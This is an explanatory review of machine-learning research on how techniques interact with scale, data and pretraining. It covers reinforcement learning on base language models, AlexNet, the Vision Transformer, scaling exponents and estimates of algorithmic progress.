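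Low-dimensional data is only part of the explanation. In *Training Flow Matching*, Gagneux, Martin and colleagues (2026) held the weighting fixed and found that, with a U-Net, velocity prediction beat both alternatives on CIFAR-10 and on 64 × 64 photographs of faces. They conclude that the amount of training data and the network's focus on local detail strongly affect which target is best. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (2026) extends the case for clean-image prediction from pixels to latent spaces with many dimensions.

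Velocity prediction can succeed if the transformer is changed. *What kills v-prediction?* (2026) shows that a network predicting velocity carries much more of the raw noisy input through its layers than one predicting the clean image. When the network predicts the clean image, a formula outside it combines its output with the noisy input to compute the velocity. Giving the transformer a similar bypass for its raw input made velocity prediction competitive again. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports an FID of 1.71 on 256 × 256 ImageNet from a redesigned transformer that predicts velocity directly, slightly better than the 1.82 of Li and He's largest model. The comparison is not controlled, because the redesigned system also learned from the features of a pretrained image model, while Li and He used no pretraining.

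Other work adjusts the target to suit the data. *Rethinking the design space of Vanilla Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes methods that learn a blend of targets during training. One learned different blends for pixels and latent spaces, and a newer one lets the blend vary between directions in the data.

The network's initial weights also matter. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) took a model trained to predict velocity in a latent space and continued training it on pixels. Velocity prediction then converged without the instability seen when training from scratch, but switching to clean-image prediction gave better scores throughout.

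## Reinforcement learning on pretrained language models

Reinforcement learning has made language models far better at mathematics and programming, but the gain depends on the model it starts from. Pretraining produces this base model by training a network to predict each token of text from the ones before it, on up to trillions of tokens. A base model can continue almost any text.

Base models are useful without reinforcement learning, so pretraining and reinforcement learning are not strict complements. But reinforcement learning without pretraining would achieve almost nothing on these tasks. Even with pretraining, the same reinforcement learning can greatly improve one base model and barely improve another.

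### Chain-of-thought prompting and model size

Developers now train models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The technique first spread as a way of writing prompts, the text that a user gives a model.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight solved examples in front of each test question. In the standard version each example gave only the answer, and in the other version it gave the working first. The models imitated whichever format they saw. Two sizes of Google's PaLM model solved these percentages of GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems:

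| Parameters | Answer only | Working first |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Compared with the small model answering directly, adding a chain of thought lowers the score by 0.8 points, using the larger model raises it by 13.0, and doing both raises it by 52.0. The additive interaction is therefore 39.8 points. The 0.8-point drop could be chance, but all seven models with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored lower on GSM8K with a chain of thought than without one.

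Wei and colleagues also checked whether the large models simply benefited from producing more text. LaMDA, another Google model, scored 6.5 percent when it gave only the answer and 14.3 percent with a chain of thought. It scored 6.4 percent when it wrote a row of dots before its answer, and 6.1 percent when it gave its reasoning after the answer. Small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, were weak at arithmetic, and sometimes repeated themselves without reaching an answer.

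Training has since enabled small models to use the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek generated about 800,000 sample answers with its reasoning model R1 and trained smaller models to imitate them, a technique called distillation. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters trained this way solved 28.9 percent of the 2024 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024 without this kind of training, solved 9.3 percent. The small models of 2022 therefore lacked something that models can gain through training as well as through greater size.

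### The training loop

DeepSeek released R1-Zero, the first version of R1, in January 2025, and *Nature* published the research that September. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate. Training repeated five steps:

1. The program picks questions whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with test cases.
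2. The model writes 16 answers to each question, with the working first. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the answers differ.
3. Fixed rules give each answer a reward for being correct and another for putting the working and the result in the right places. They do not judge the working itself.
4. The program compares each answer with the others in its group. The answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
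5. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one round can push any token, and a penalty keeps the model close to a recent copy of itself.

Each update used 512 answers to 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 updates.

If 4 of the 16 answers to a question are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, ignoring the reward for format. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

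This is why the base model matters so much. If it answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

which is 81 percent when p is 10 percent, but only 1.6 percent when p is 0.1 percent. AlphaGo Zero could start from random parameters because every game of Go has a winner, however badly both sides play. A language model with random parameters would write meaningless strings of tokens and practically never earn a reward for a correct answer.

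R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7 percent. The model's written reasoning grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its results and tried other approaches, although no rule rewarded it for doing so.

Early in the project, DeepSeek had tried the same approach on smaller base models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers got longer but became repetitive. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially, and DeepSeek concludes that reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity.

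Another DeepSeek experiment suggests that size is not the whole explanation. DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, and reached 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The model had 7 billion parameters, the same number as one of the models that failed. DeepSeek gives no scores for the failed runs and doesn't say how long they lasted, so those runs are weaker evidence than the successes.

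### Checking and backtracking

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two base models of the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on the puzzle Countdown. The player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32, because (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Both models started with low scores. After the same 250 training steps, Qwen reached about 60 percent and Llama about 30 percent.

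Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen habits that appear in successful answers, so Gandhi and colleagues suspected that Llama lacked the habits it needed. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, write Countdown solutions full of checking and backtracking, and briefly trained Llama on them, a step they call priming. When they then repeated the reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen.

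In control experiments, Llama did equally well when every solution used for priming had a wrong final answer, so it had not simply learned correct solutions. When the solutions contained no working, or filler text of the same length, its score stayed at 30 to 35 percent. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters still rarely backtracked, so increasing the model's size was not enough to produce the habit.

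Claude's solutions were all about Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general material. They selected one set of mathematics web pages that showed the habits and another that mostly did not, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both in the same question-and-answer format. Continued pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the first set let Llama match Qwen after reinforcement learning. The same amount of the second set produced only limited improvement.

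The experiments are convincing for Countdown, but trial and error works particularly well in that game. During reinforcement learning, Llama checked its work and backtracked more often, but it less often set subgoals or worked backwards from the target, two habits it had also learned from the solutions. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to depend on different habits.

### Changing the data before reinforcement learning

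Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The model still learns to predict text, but from a smaller and more carefully chosen collection. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used mid-training to find out what Llama lacked in ordinary mathematics.

Without mid-training, reinforcement learning on competition problems steadily improved Qwen2.5-3B, but Llama-3.2-3B improved little and got worse on GSM8K. The Llama model typically gave a final answer immediately and then repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

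Zengzhi Wang and his colleagues then trained copies of Llama on 20 billion tokens from different collections of mathematical web pages. The copies differed only slightly before reinforcement learning. It greatly improved the copies trained on two MegaMath collections, but one trained on FineMath gained little and fell into the same repetition as the original Llama.

A longer run showed the same pattern. Copies trained on 70 and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the copy trained on 100 billion did better after it, so the base model's score did not reflect the benefit of the extra 30 billion tokens.

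Replacing a tenth of the web pages with short worked examples did not by itself bring any improvement after reinforcement learning. But when 1 percent of the mixture was general instruction-following data, the model with short examples pulled ahead after 200 steps. Wang and colleagues say that the instruction data "unlocks the potential" of the examples, which would mean the two complement each other. However, they don't describe a run with instruction data and no worked examples, so the instruction data might have helped just as much alone.

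Long worked examples helped more but made reinforcement learning unstable, with sudden drops in performance and very long answers. Raising the length limit in stages, from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, solved the problem.

After the final recipe's 220 billion tokens of mid-training, followed by reinforcement learning, Llama performed as well as Qwen. Part of the improvement came from stronger models, because the most successful version trained partly on solutions distilled from DeepSeek's models.

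### How little the base model needs

Nobody outside Alibaba or Meta knows exactly what data Qwen and Llama were pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models of 100 million parameters entirely on artificial word problems. They controlled how many arithmetic operations each problem needed and the setting of its story, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

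In one experiment, a model was pretrained on problems set in two kinds of story. Problems with the first kind of story took 2 to 20 operations to solve. Problems with the second kind took only 2, and their share of the data varied between runs. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally, at every length. When the second kind had made up none or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve longer problems of that kind. With 1 percent, it succeeded even on those with 20 operations.

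A tiny share of simple examples can thus determine whether reinforcement learning works. The 1 percent threshold comes from experiments with these small models and artificial problems, and larger models may need a different share.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ways to use a fixed amount of computation after pretraining. Combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest problems. Giving most of the computation to mid-training worked best for problems slightly longer than those in pretraining, while giving most of it to reinforcement learning worked best for much longer ones.

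### Gains from random rewards

Some base models improve even when the rewards contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so only 7.7 points depended on the rewards being correct. Other model families responded differently. OLMo2-7B, for example, gained substantially only when the rewards were related to correctness.

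Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so the 21.4 points must come from something Qwen had already learned. *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect to the clipping rule in the training loop, which can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. For example, if the rule stops pushing a token's probability up or down once it has changed by a fifth, a token at 90 percent has limits of 72 and 108 percent. A probability can't exceed 100 percent, so the rule only stops the downward pushes. Random pushes therefore make likely tokens even more likely, which helps if the model's usual behavior is good.

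Other researchers suspect that Qwen had seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) attributes unreliable results to contamination, the presence of benchmark problems in the pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that specific layers in Qwen models switch from reasoning to recalling memorised answers after training with spurious rewards. But it classifies questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which could also be true of questions the model had learned to solve.

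*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems from outside Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. It found that random rewards with clipping mainly change the model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. This finding is compatible with the memorisation explanation, since a model that concentrates on its most likely tokens could recall memorised answers more reliably as well as reason more consistently.

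The base model before reinforcement learning is a poor baseline for judging what correct rewards contribute. A run with random rewards is a better one. Shao and colleagues also recommend testing methods on several model families, because Qwen improves so easily. This doubt applies less to the Countdown results, because Qwen started with a low score there and priming changed Llama's result while the reinforcement learning stayed the same.

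### New abilities or existing ones

Researchers disagree about whether correct rewards teach a model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that these rewards mostly make existing abilities more reliable. It uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

An invented example shows why the choice of k in pass@k matters. A base model solves each of two problems in 10 percent of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 10 to 45 percent, but its pass@128 falls from almost 100 to 50 percent.

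Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and questions about images, models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given a few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each. The trained models' reasoning was also already probable under the base models, which suggests that training favored reasoning that the base models could already produce. Distillation, by contrast, let models solve problems they could not solve before.

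A model with 128 attempts may hit the right number by accident, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had found at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Programming tasks, where guessing rarely passes the tests, gave the same overall result.

Deciding what should count as an existing ability is harder. Yue and colleagues concede that random tokens would eventually produce a solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Any limit on k, the number of attempts allowed, is therefore a practical choice. A user who cannot check answers gets little benefit from one correct solution among 128, so raising pass@1 can matter a great deal even if pass@128 falls.

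Zhang and colleagues found both outcomes with a model pretrained on artificial problems of 2 to 10 operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20, which the base model had almost never solved. The largest improvement was 42 percent. There was no improvement when the training problems were much too hard.

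This would explain why earlier studies disagreed. Yue and colleagues mostly used standard mathematics and programming benchmarks, which pretraining already covers well. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies that found the opposite using tasks that were rare in pretraining. In one, models learned to combine functions in ways their base models could not. The newly solved problems in Zhang and colleagues' own test still used arithmetic operations from pretraining, so the new ability was combining more of those operations correctly.

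Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that longer training and better exploration might change it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, in which the choice of problems changes as training proceeds, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend training on problems that the model fails on the first attempt but solves within many attempts, and choosing new problems as it improves, so that problems once too hard to earn any reward become solvable.

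## Methods that pay off only with enough data or computing power

Some methods perform poorly until researchers have more data or faster computers. Convolutional networks existed for more than twenty years before both were available. The Vision Transformer performed worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million photographs, but better when trained on 300 million. Data and computation help almost every method, so they are rarely strict complements of any one technique. The outcome depends on whether they help one method more than its rivals.

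### AlexNet

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner detects it anywhere. Researchers were already training such networks in the 1980s by backpropagation, which computes the error signal layer by layer.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes AlexNet, the neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used to win that year's ImageNet competition. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors, chips that were built for video games and can do many simple calculations at once. The training set had 1.2 million labelled photographs, while earlier labelled sets typically had tens of thousands.

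The competition counted an answer as wrong if the true label was not among the system's five best guesses. The winning entry had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which used hand-designed image features. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all 15 million ImageNet photographs. A single network without the extra data had an error rate of 18.2 percent, still 8 points lower than the runner-up's.

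Krizhevsky and his colleagues measured some of AlexNet's parts separately. Points in this table refer to the share of photographs for which the network's first guess was wrong:

| Part | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Rectified units | Six times faster training on CIFAR-10 |
| Any one of the middle convolutional layers | About 2 points |
| A second processor, allowing a larger network | 1.7 points |
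| Normalising nearby outputs | 1.4 points |
| Random colour changes | More than 1 point |
| Overlapping regions when summarising outputs | 0.4 points |
| Dropout | No error figure |
| Random crops and reflections | No error figure |

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The older tanh function flattens out for large inputs, which weakens the error signal. A four-layer network trained six times faster with ReLU than with tanh, with the learning rate tuned separately for each function. If computing power doubles every two years, hardware improvements alone would take about five years to produce the same speed-up. The speed-up was more useful on a large dataset, because the main problem on small ones was overfitting, which faster training does not solve.

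Dropout sets half the outputs in a layer to zero at random for each training example, so that no unit can rely on particular others. AlexNet overfitted substantially without it. Dropout made training take about twice as many steps, so it used extra computation to make up for a shortage of data.

None of these tests varied the amount of data or computing power. The runner-up had the same 1.2 million photographs, so the data alone did not produce the result. But Krizhevsky and his colleagues did not train AlexNet on a much smaller share of ImageNet, or a network from 1989 on all of it. Their results therefore don't show how much of the 8-point difference depended on the data, on the larger network that graphics processors made practical, or on recent inventions such as dropout.

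### The hardware lottery

In an epilogue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, AlexNet's creators call the labelled dataset the essential missing ingredient. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, puts more weight on the chips. She uses the title term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

According to Sara Hooker, researchers invented backpropagation in 1963, reinvented it twice, and combined it with deep convolutional networks in 1989. Training such a network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and ordinary processors were slow at this because they fetch data from memory through a single channel. Graphics processors handle this work far better, and researchers began using them for it in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network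 that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

Software also mattered, because until the mid-1990s AI researchers favoured LISP and Prolog, which suited systems of logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to write.

Hooker's recent example is the capsule network, an image classifier designed to handle rotated objects better. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips optimised for multiplying tables of numbers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry about text diffusion, which might be better than Transformers in the long run but lacks efficient hardware.

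The argument is hard to test, as Hooker concedes, because nobody can rerun the history of a field on different chips. Her main historical example is also an idea that eventually succeeded. Such cases show that unsuitable hardware can delay a good idea, but not how often it makes an idea fail.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, tried a network that applies attention separately along the rows and columns of an image. It was reasonably accurate for the number of arithmetic operations it used, but the available code ran too slowly on Google's chips for large experiments. They kept their main design, the Vision Transformer, as close as possible to the Transformer used for text, partly because fast software already existed for the text version.

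### The Vision Transformer

The Vision Transformer cuts a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 square patches and treats them like the tokens of a text. Attention lets each patch use information from every other patch from the first layer. A convolutional network is designed around the facts that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. A Vision Transformer has to learn both from examples, and before training, nothing in it indicates which patches are neighbours.

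Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained Vision Transformers on three datasets of increasing size, then trained each briefly on ImageNet and tested it there. For comparison they used a large residual network from Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, which has 928 million parameters. Accuracy on ImageNet, in percent:

| Photographs in first training | Residual network | Transformer, 86 million parameters | Transformer, 307 million | Transformer, 632 million |
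|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 81.30 | 77.91 | 76.53 | not reported |
| 14 million | 85.39 | 83.97 | 85.15 | 85.13 |
| 303 million | 87.54 | 84.15 | 87.12 | 88.04 |

With the smallest dataset, the better Transformer scored 3.4 points below the residual network. With 14 million photographs the two were almost level, and with 303 million the largest Transformer was ahead. Sharper test images and averaged parameters raised its score to 88.55. It also needed only about a quarter as much chip time as the residual network.

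The networks in the table differ in size and training settings as well as in design, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues ran a more controlled test on random subsets of the largest dataset, using the same settings for every subset. A small Transformer did much worse than a residual network of similar computational cost on 9 million photographs, but better on 90 million or more. Because the order reverses, rescaling the scores cannot remove this interaction between design and data. The Transformer's advantage depends on having enough data, but more data also helps without a Transformer, since the large residual network in the table gained 6.2 points from it.

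Model size and dataset size interact in the same way. Going from 86 to 307 million parameters lowered the Transformer's accuracy by 1.4 points on the smallest dataset and raised it by 3.0 on the largest. Kolesnikov and colleagues likewise found that enlarging only the residual network or only the dataset can make results worse, and that both have to grow together.

Built-in knowledge of images can partly replace scale. Dosovitskiy and colleagues put a residual network in front of the Transformer, so that its input patches came from convolutional filters. This helped when computing power was limited, but the benefit disappeared as computing power increased. In the longest runs, a Transformer with 307 million parameters scored 87.12 percent both with and without the residual network.

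The need for hundreds of millions of photographs turned out to be exaggerated. Two months later, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, trained the 86-million-parameter design on ImageNet alone. With a better training procedure, including heavier use of altered copies of each photograph, it reached 83.1 percent accuracy at the image size used in the table. The new procedure gave about five-sixths of the gain that Dosovitskiy and colleagues got from 300 million extra photographs.

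Touvron and colleagues then trained the Transformer, as a student, to match both the true labels and the answers of another network, its teacher. A convolutional teacher with 80.0 percent accuracy produced a student that scored 82.7 percent, while a more accurate Transformer teacher, at 81.8 percent, produced one that scored only 81.9 percent. They think a convolutional teacher passes on some of its built-in assumptions about images. The best student reached 85.2 percent, more than the same design had scored after training on 303 million photographs.

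Convolutional networks still had a small advantage on limited data. Touvron and colleagues trained one with 84 million parameters on the same photographs with the same alterations, and it scored 82.9 percent. The Transformer without a teacher scored 81.8 percent at the standard image size. Transformers therefore did need more help than convolutional networks, as the 2020 result indicated, but a good training recipe or a teacher could provide much of the accuracy that had seemed to require more data.

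### Scaling exponents

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM in language modeling changes with the amount of computation. The LSTM is an older recurrent design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size.

As computation C grows, a language model's loss falls towards a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself, which they estimate at 1.9. The part above the floor closely follows

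L = A × C^(−a)

where A is a constant and a is the size of the scaling exponent, which says how fast the error falls. The fitted exponents are −0.093 for a modern Transformer and −0.067 for an LSTM. Ten times as much computation therefore cuts the excess loss by 19 percent with the Transformer and 14 percent with the LSTM. Halving it takes about 1,700 times as much computation with the Transformer and 31,000 times as much with the LSTM.

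The compute-equivalent gain follows from the same formula. Reaching an excess loss L takes computation of

C = (A / L)^(1/a)

The ratio of the LSTM's computing requirement to the Transformer's is proportional to L^(−4.2), where L is the excess loss, because 1/0.067 − 1/0.093 is about 4.2. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as the target loss falls. It needs 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM at an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times less at 2.5.

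If two methods have different exponents, their curves must cross somewhere. Extrapolating these two curves puts the crossing at around 10¹³ operations, below which the LSTM would be better. The fits begin at 10¹⁶ operations, a thousand times higher, so this estimate is unreliable, but it illustrates how a method that does worse in every small test could still do better in every large one.

Most changes do not have this property. A 2017-style Transformer has an exponent of −0.089, close to that of a modern Transformer, so later refinements mainly shifted the curve without making it much steeper. Earlier studies gave conflicting results on whether a network's design affects the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite several that found little difference and one on speech that found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs.

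Counting operations also leaves out the kind of advantage Hooker describes. An LSTM has to process a text's tokens in order, while a Transformer can process them in parallel during training, which suits graphics processors. The Transformer's advantage is therefore probably larger in training time than in number of operations.

### How one invention can look like continuing progress

Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers once and invent nothing afterwards, but spend more on computation every year. To match each year's Transformer, an LSTM would need a multiple of its computation, and that multiple grows every year. Anyone who uses the LSTM as the baseline will measure steady algorithmic progress, even though the algorithm has not changed since the switch.

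Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They assume that these layers halve the computation needed at every scale. The series improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because its advantage over the ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two.

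In a widely cited study of hundreds of language models, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of only about 76, even after adding other studies' estimates for mixture-of-experts layers, data and the way programs split text into tokens.

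Extrapolating their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gave a much larger total factor of 3,360. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352, a correction to the balance between model size and data contributed 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6 (the total was calculated before rounding). The first two made up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

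### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so developers must divide any increase between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of the increase into model size. Under their rule, 100 times the computation means about 29 times as many parameters but 3.5 times as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this rule in 2022. They found that parameters and text should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla on that basis.

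Later studies attributed Kaplan and colleagues' error partly to small models, whose parameters they had not fully counted. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula for the compute wasted by this error, the two rules are equally efficient at 10¹⁹ operations, so a developer who compared them at that scale would have found no reason to switch. The newer rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.7 at the 2023 budget and about 18 at 10²⁴.

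The calculation assumes that Hoffmann and colleagues' law is exactly right and that developers followed the older rule until 2022. For many models, only the developer knows whether it followed that rule, so the factor of 3.7 is what the correction could have saved.

### How uncertain the total is

All the models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters and processed passages of only 128 tokens. The total of 3,360 depends on extending their curves to about 100,000 times as much computation, so a small change in their slopes would change the total substantially.

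Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger. If the curves keep their measured values at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860, a factor of 74. If the constants A stay fixed instead, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. The second range is less informative because changing an exponent without adjusting A predicts losses that contradict the measurements at scales already tested. Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 6,930 in an earlier version of the calculation, which the abstract for a 2026 machine-learning conference still reflects.

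The statistical error in the exponents is much smaller than the 25 percent they tested. Tuning is a more serious concern. They tuned the learning rate for both designs, but researchers spent years working out how to scale Transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap in slope, which accounts for most of the estimated progress.

The estimate of 22,000 that Gundlach and colleagues were trying to explain is also uncertain. They cite a 2025 note in which Parker Whitfill argues that it suffers from selection bias. Developers' use of computation is correlated with the efficiency of their algorithms, so historical data cannot cleanly separate the two. Correcting for this might reduce the estimate by about a factor of ten. The 3,360 would then more than account for it, leaving no gap of 6.5 to explain.

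### Progress at a fixed budget

In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), Tillman uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate how fast algorithms would have improved from 2017 to 2025 if computing budgets had stayed the same. With the actual growth in computation, efficiency rose by a factor of 21,400, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ operations, it would have risen by a factor of 155, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the switch to Transformers.

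Tillman thinks that even the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues may understate how much progress depended on scale, because it treats the saving from mixture-of-experts layers as a constant factor of 2. Two other studies find that the saving grows with computation, though they disagree about its size. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² operations, and the other estimates a factor of 20 at 10²⁰.

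If the benefits of future methods also depend on scale, limits on the size of training runs would slow algorithmic progress more than earlier estimates implied. Such methods would also be hard to keep undiscovered while computation grows, because their advantage would become obvious even in a badly made version. The rate of progress at a fixed computing budget is harder to predict. Past progress at constant computation was slower than people had thought, which suggests that future progress would be slower than expected too. But the historical rate may be a poor guide, because a larger fixed budget might let researchers find methods that no one could have recognised at today's scale.

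The evidence that results depend on scale is strongest for pretraining loss. Tillman considers it likely that reinforcement learning with checkable answers also gains from scale, which would fit DeepSeek's failures with small models, but knows of no study that measures this. Other methods may become less useful as computing power increases. The article cites a study which found that filtering low-quality text out of training data helps when computing power is scarce, but that with enough computing power it is best not to filter at all.

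## Small changes to language-model training, tested singly and together

The earlier cases became well known because a combination succeeded, so they are poor evidence of how often techniques depend on each other. Small changes to language models are a fairer sample. Most of the helpful ones have almost independent effects, and when they do interact, they can either strengthen or weaken each other. The clearest dependence involves the optimiser, the rule that turns the gradient into changes in the parameters.

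### Four changes since 2017

Besides fitting scaling curves, Gundlach and colleagues tested four differences between a modern Transformer and the 2017 design:

- **SwiGLU activation.** The layer computes two sets of numbers from its input and multiplies them together. The older GeLU function transforms a single set.
- **Normalisation before the layer.** The modern model rescales only the input to each block's layers and leaves the shortcut alone, while the 2017 design rescales the sum of the two. The modern model also uses RMSNorm, a simpler form of layer normalisation that doesn't subtract the average.
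- **Rotary position encoding.** Attention compares the lists of numbers that represent two tokens. Rotary encoding turns each list through an angle that grows with the token's position, so the comparison reflects how far apart the tokens are. The 2017 design adds a pattern of sine waves to each token's input.
- **Cosine learning-rate decay.** The learning rate falls along a cosine curve, instead of in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps.

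One study replaced components of a modern 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Normalisation before the layer | After the layer | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
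| Rotary encoding | Sine waves | 1.44 |
| Cosine decay | Square-root decay | under 1.05 |

The effects of the individual changes multiply to 3.55, but a model with all the older components needed only 1.33 times as much computation as the modern one.

### Complements that look like substitutes

Gundlach and colleagues' leave-one-out tests suggest that the changes are complements, although their term "sub-multiplicative" makes the changes sound like substitutes. When the effects of removing each change are multiplied together, the product is larger than the combined effect of all the changes. This is expected for complements, whereas substitutes would give a smaller product.

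Their own explanation fits this reading. They suggest that a Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because it is incompatible with the other parts. Swapping only the engine would then exaggerate how much engines have improved.

If the changes interact only in pairs, the true joint gain is the geometric mean of the leave-one-out and add-one estimates. With a joint gain of 1.33 and a leave-one-out estimate of 3.55, the add-one estimate would be 1.33² / 3.55, or about 0.5. This means the four changes, each added alone to the 2017 design, would on balance have doubled the computation needed. Gundlach and colleagues did not run those tests.

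The figure of 1.33 is doubtful because it comes from scaling curves fitted to runs of at least 10¹⁶ operations, whereas reaching a loss of 5.3 takes only about 10¹⁵. A footnote gives a joint gain of 2.7, measured from individual training curves. This comparison is fairer because the single effects were not based on scaling curves either. The product of the single effects is then only 1.3 times the joint gain, an average excess of about 5 percent for each of the six possible pairs. The add-one estimate rises to about 2, so the changes would mostly have helped on their own.

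Even this small excess could partly reflect tuning. Gundlach and colleagues normally tried three learning rates for each single swap, but eight at each of 11 sizes for the complete old and new designs. If the models with a single swap were less well tuned, the measured effect of each swap would be too large. The appendix also describes the baseline as identical to the modern model, which uses SwiGLU, but lists GeLU as the baseline's activation function. If the baseline did use GeLU, the other tests were not strictly leave-one-out.

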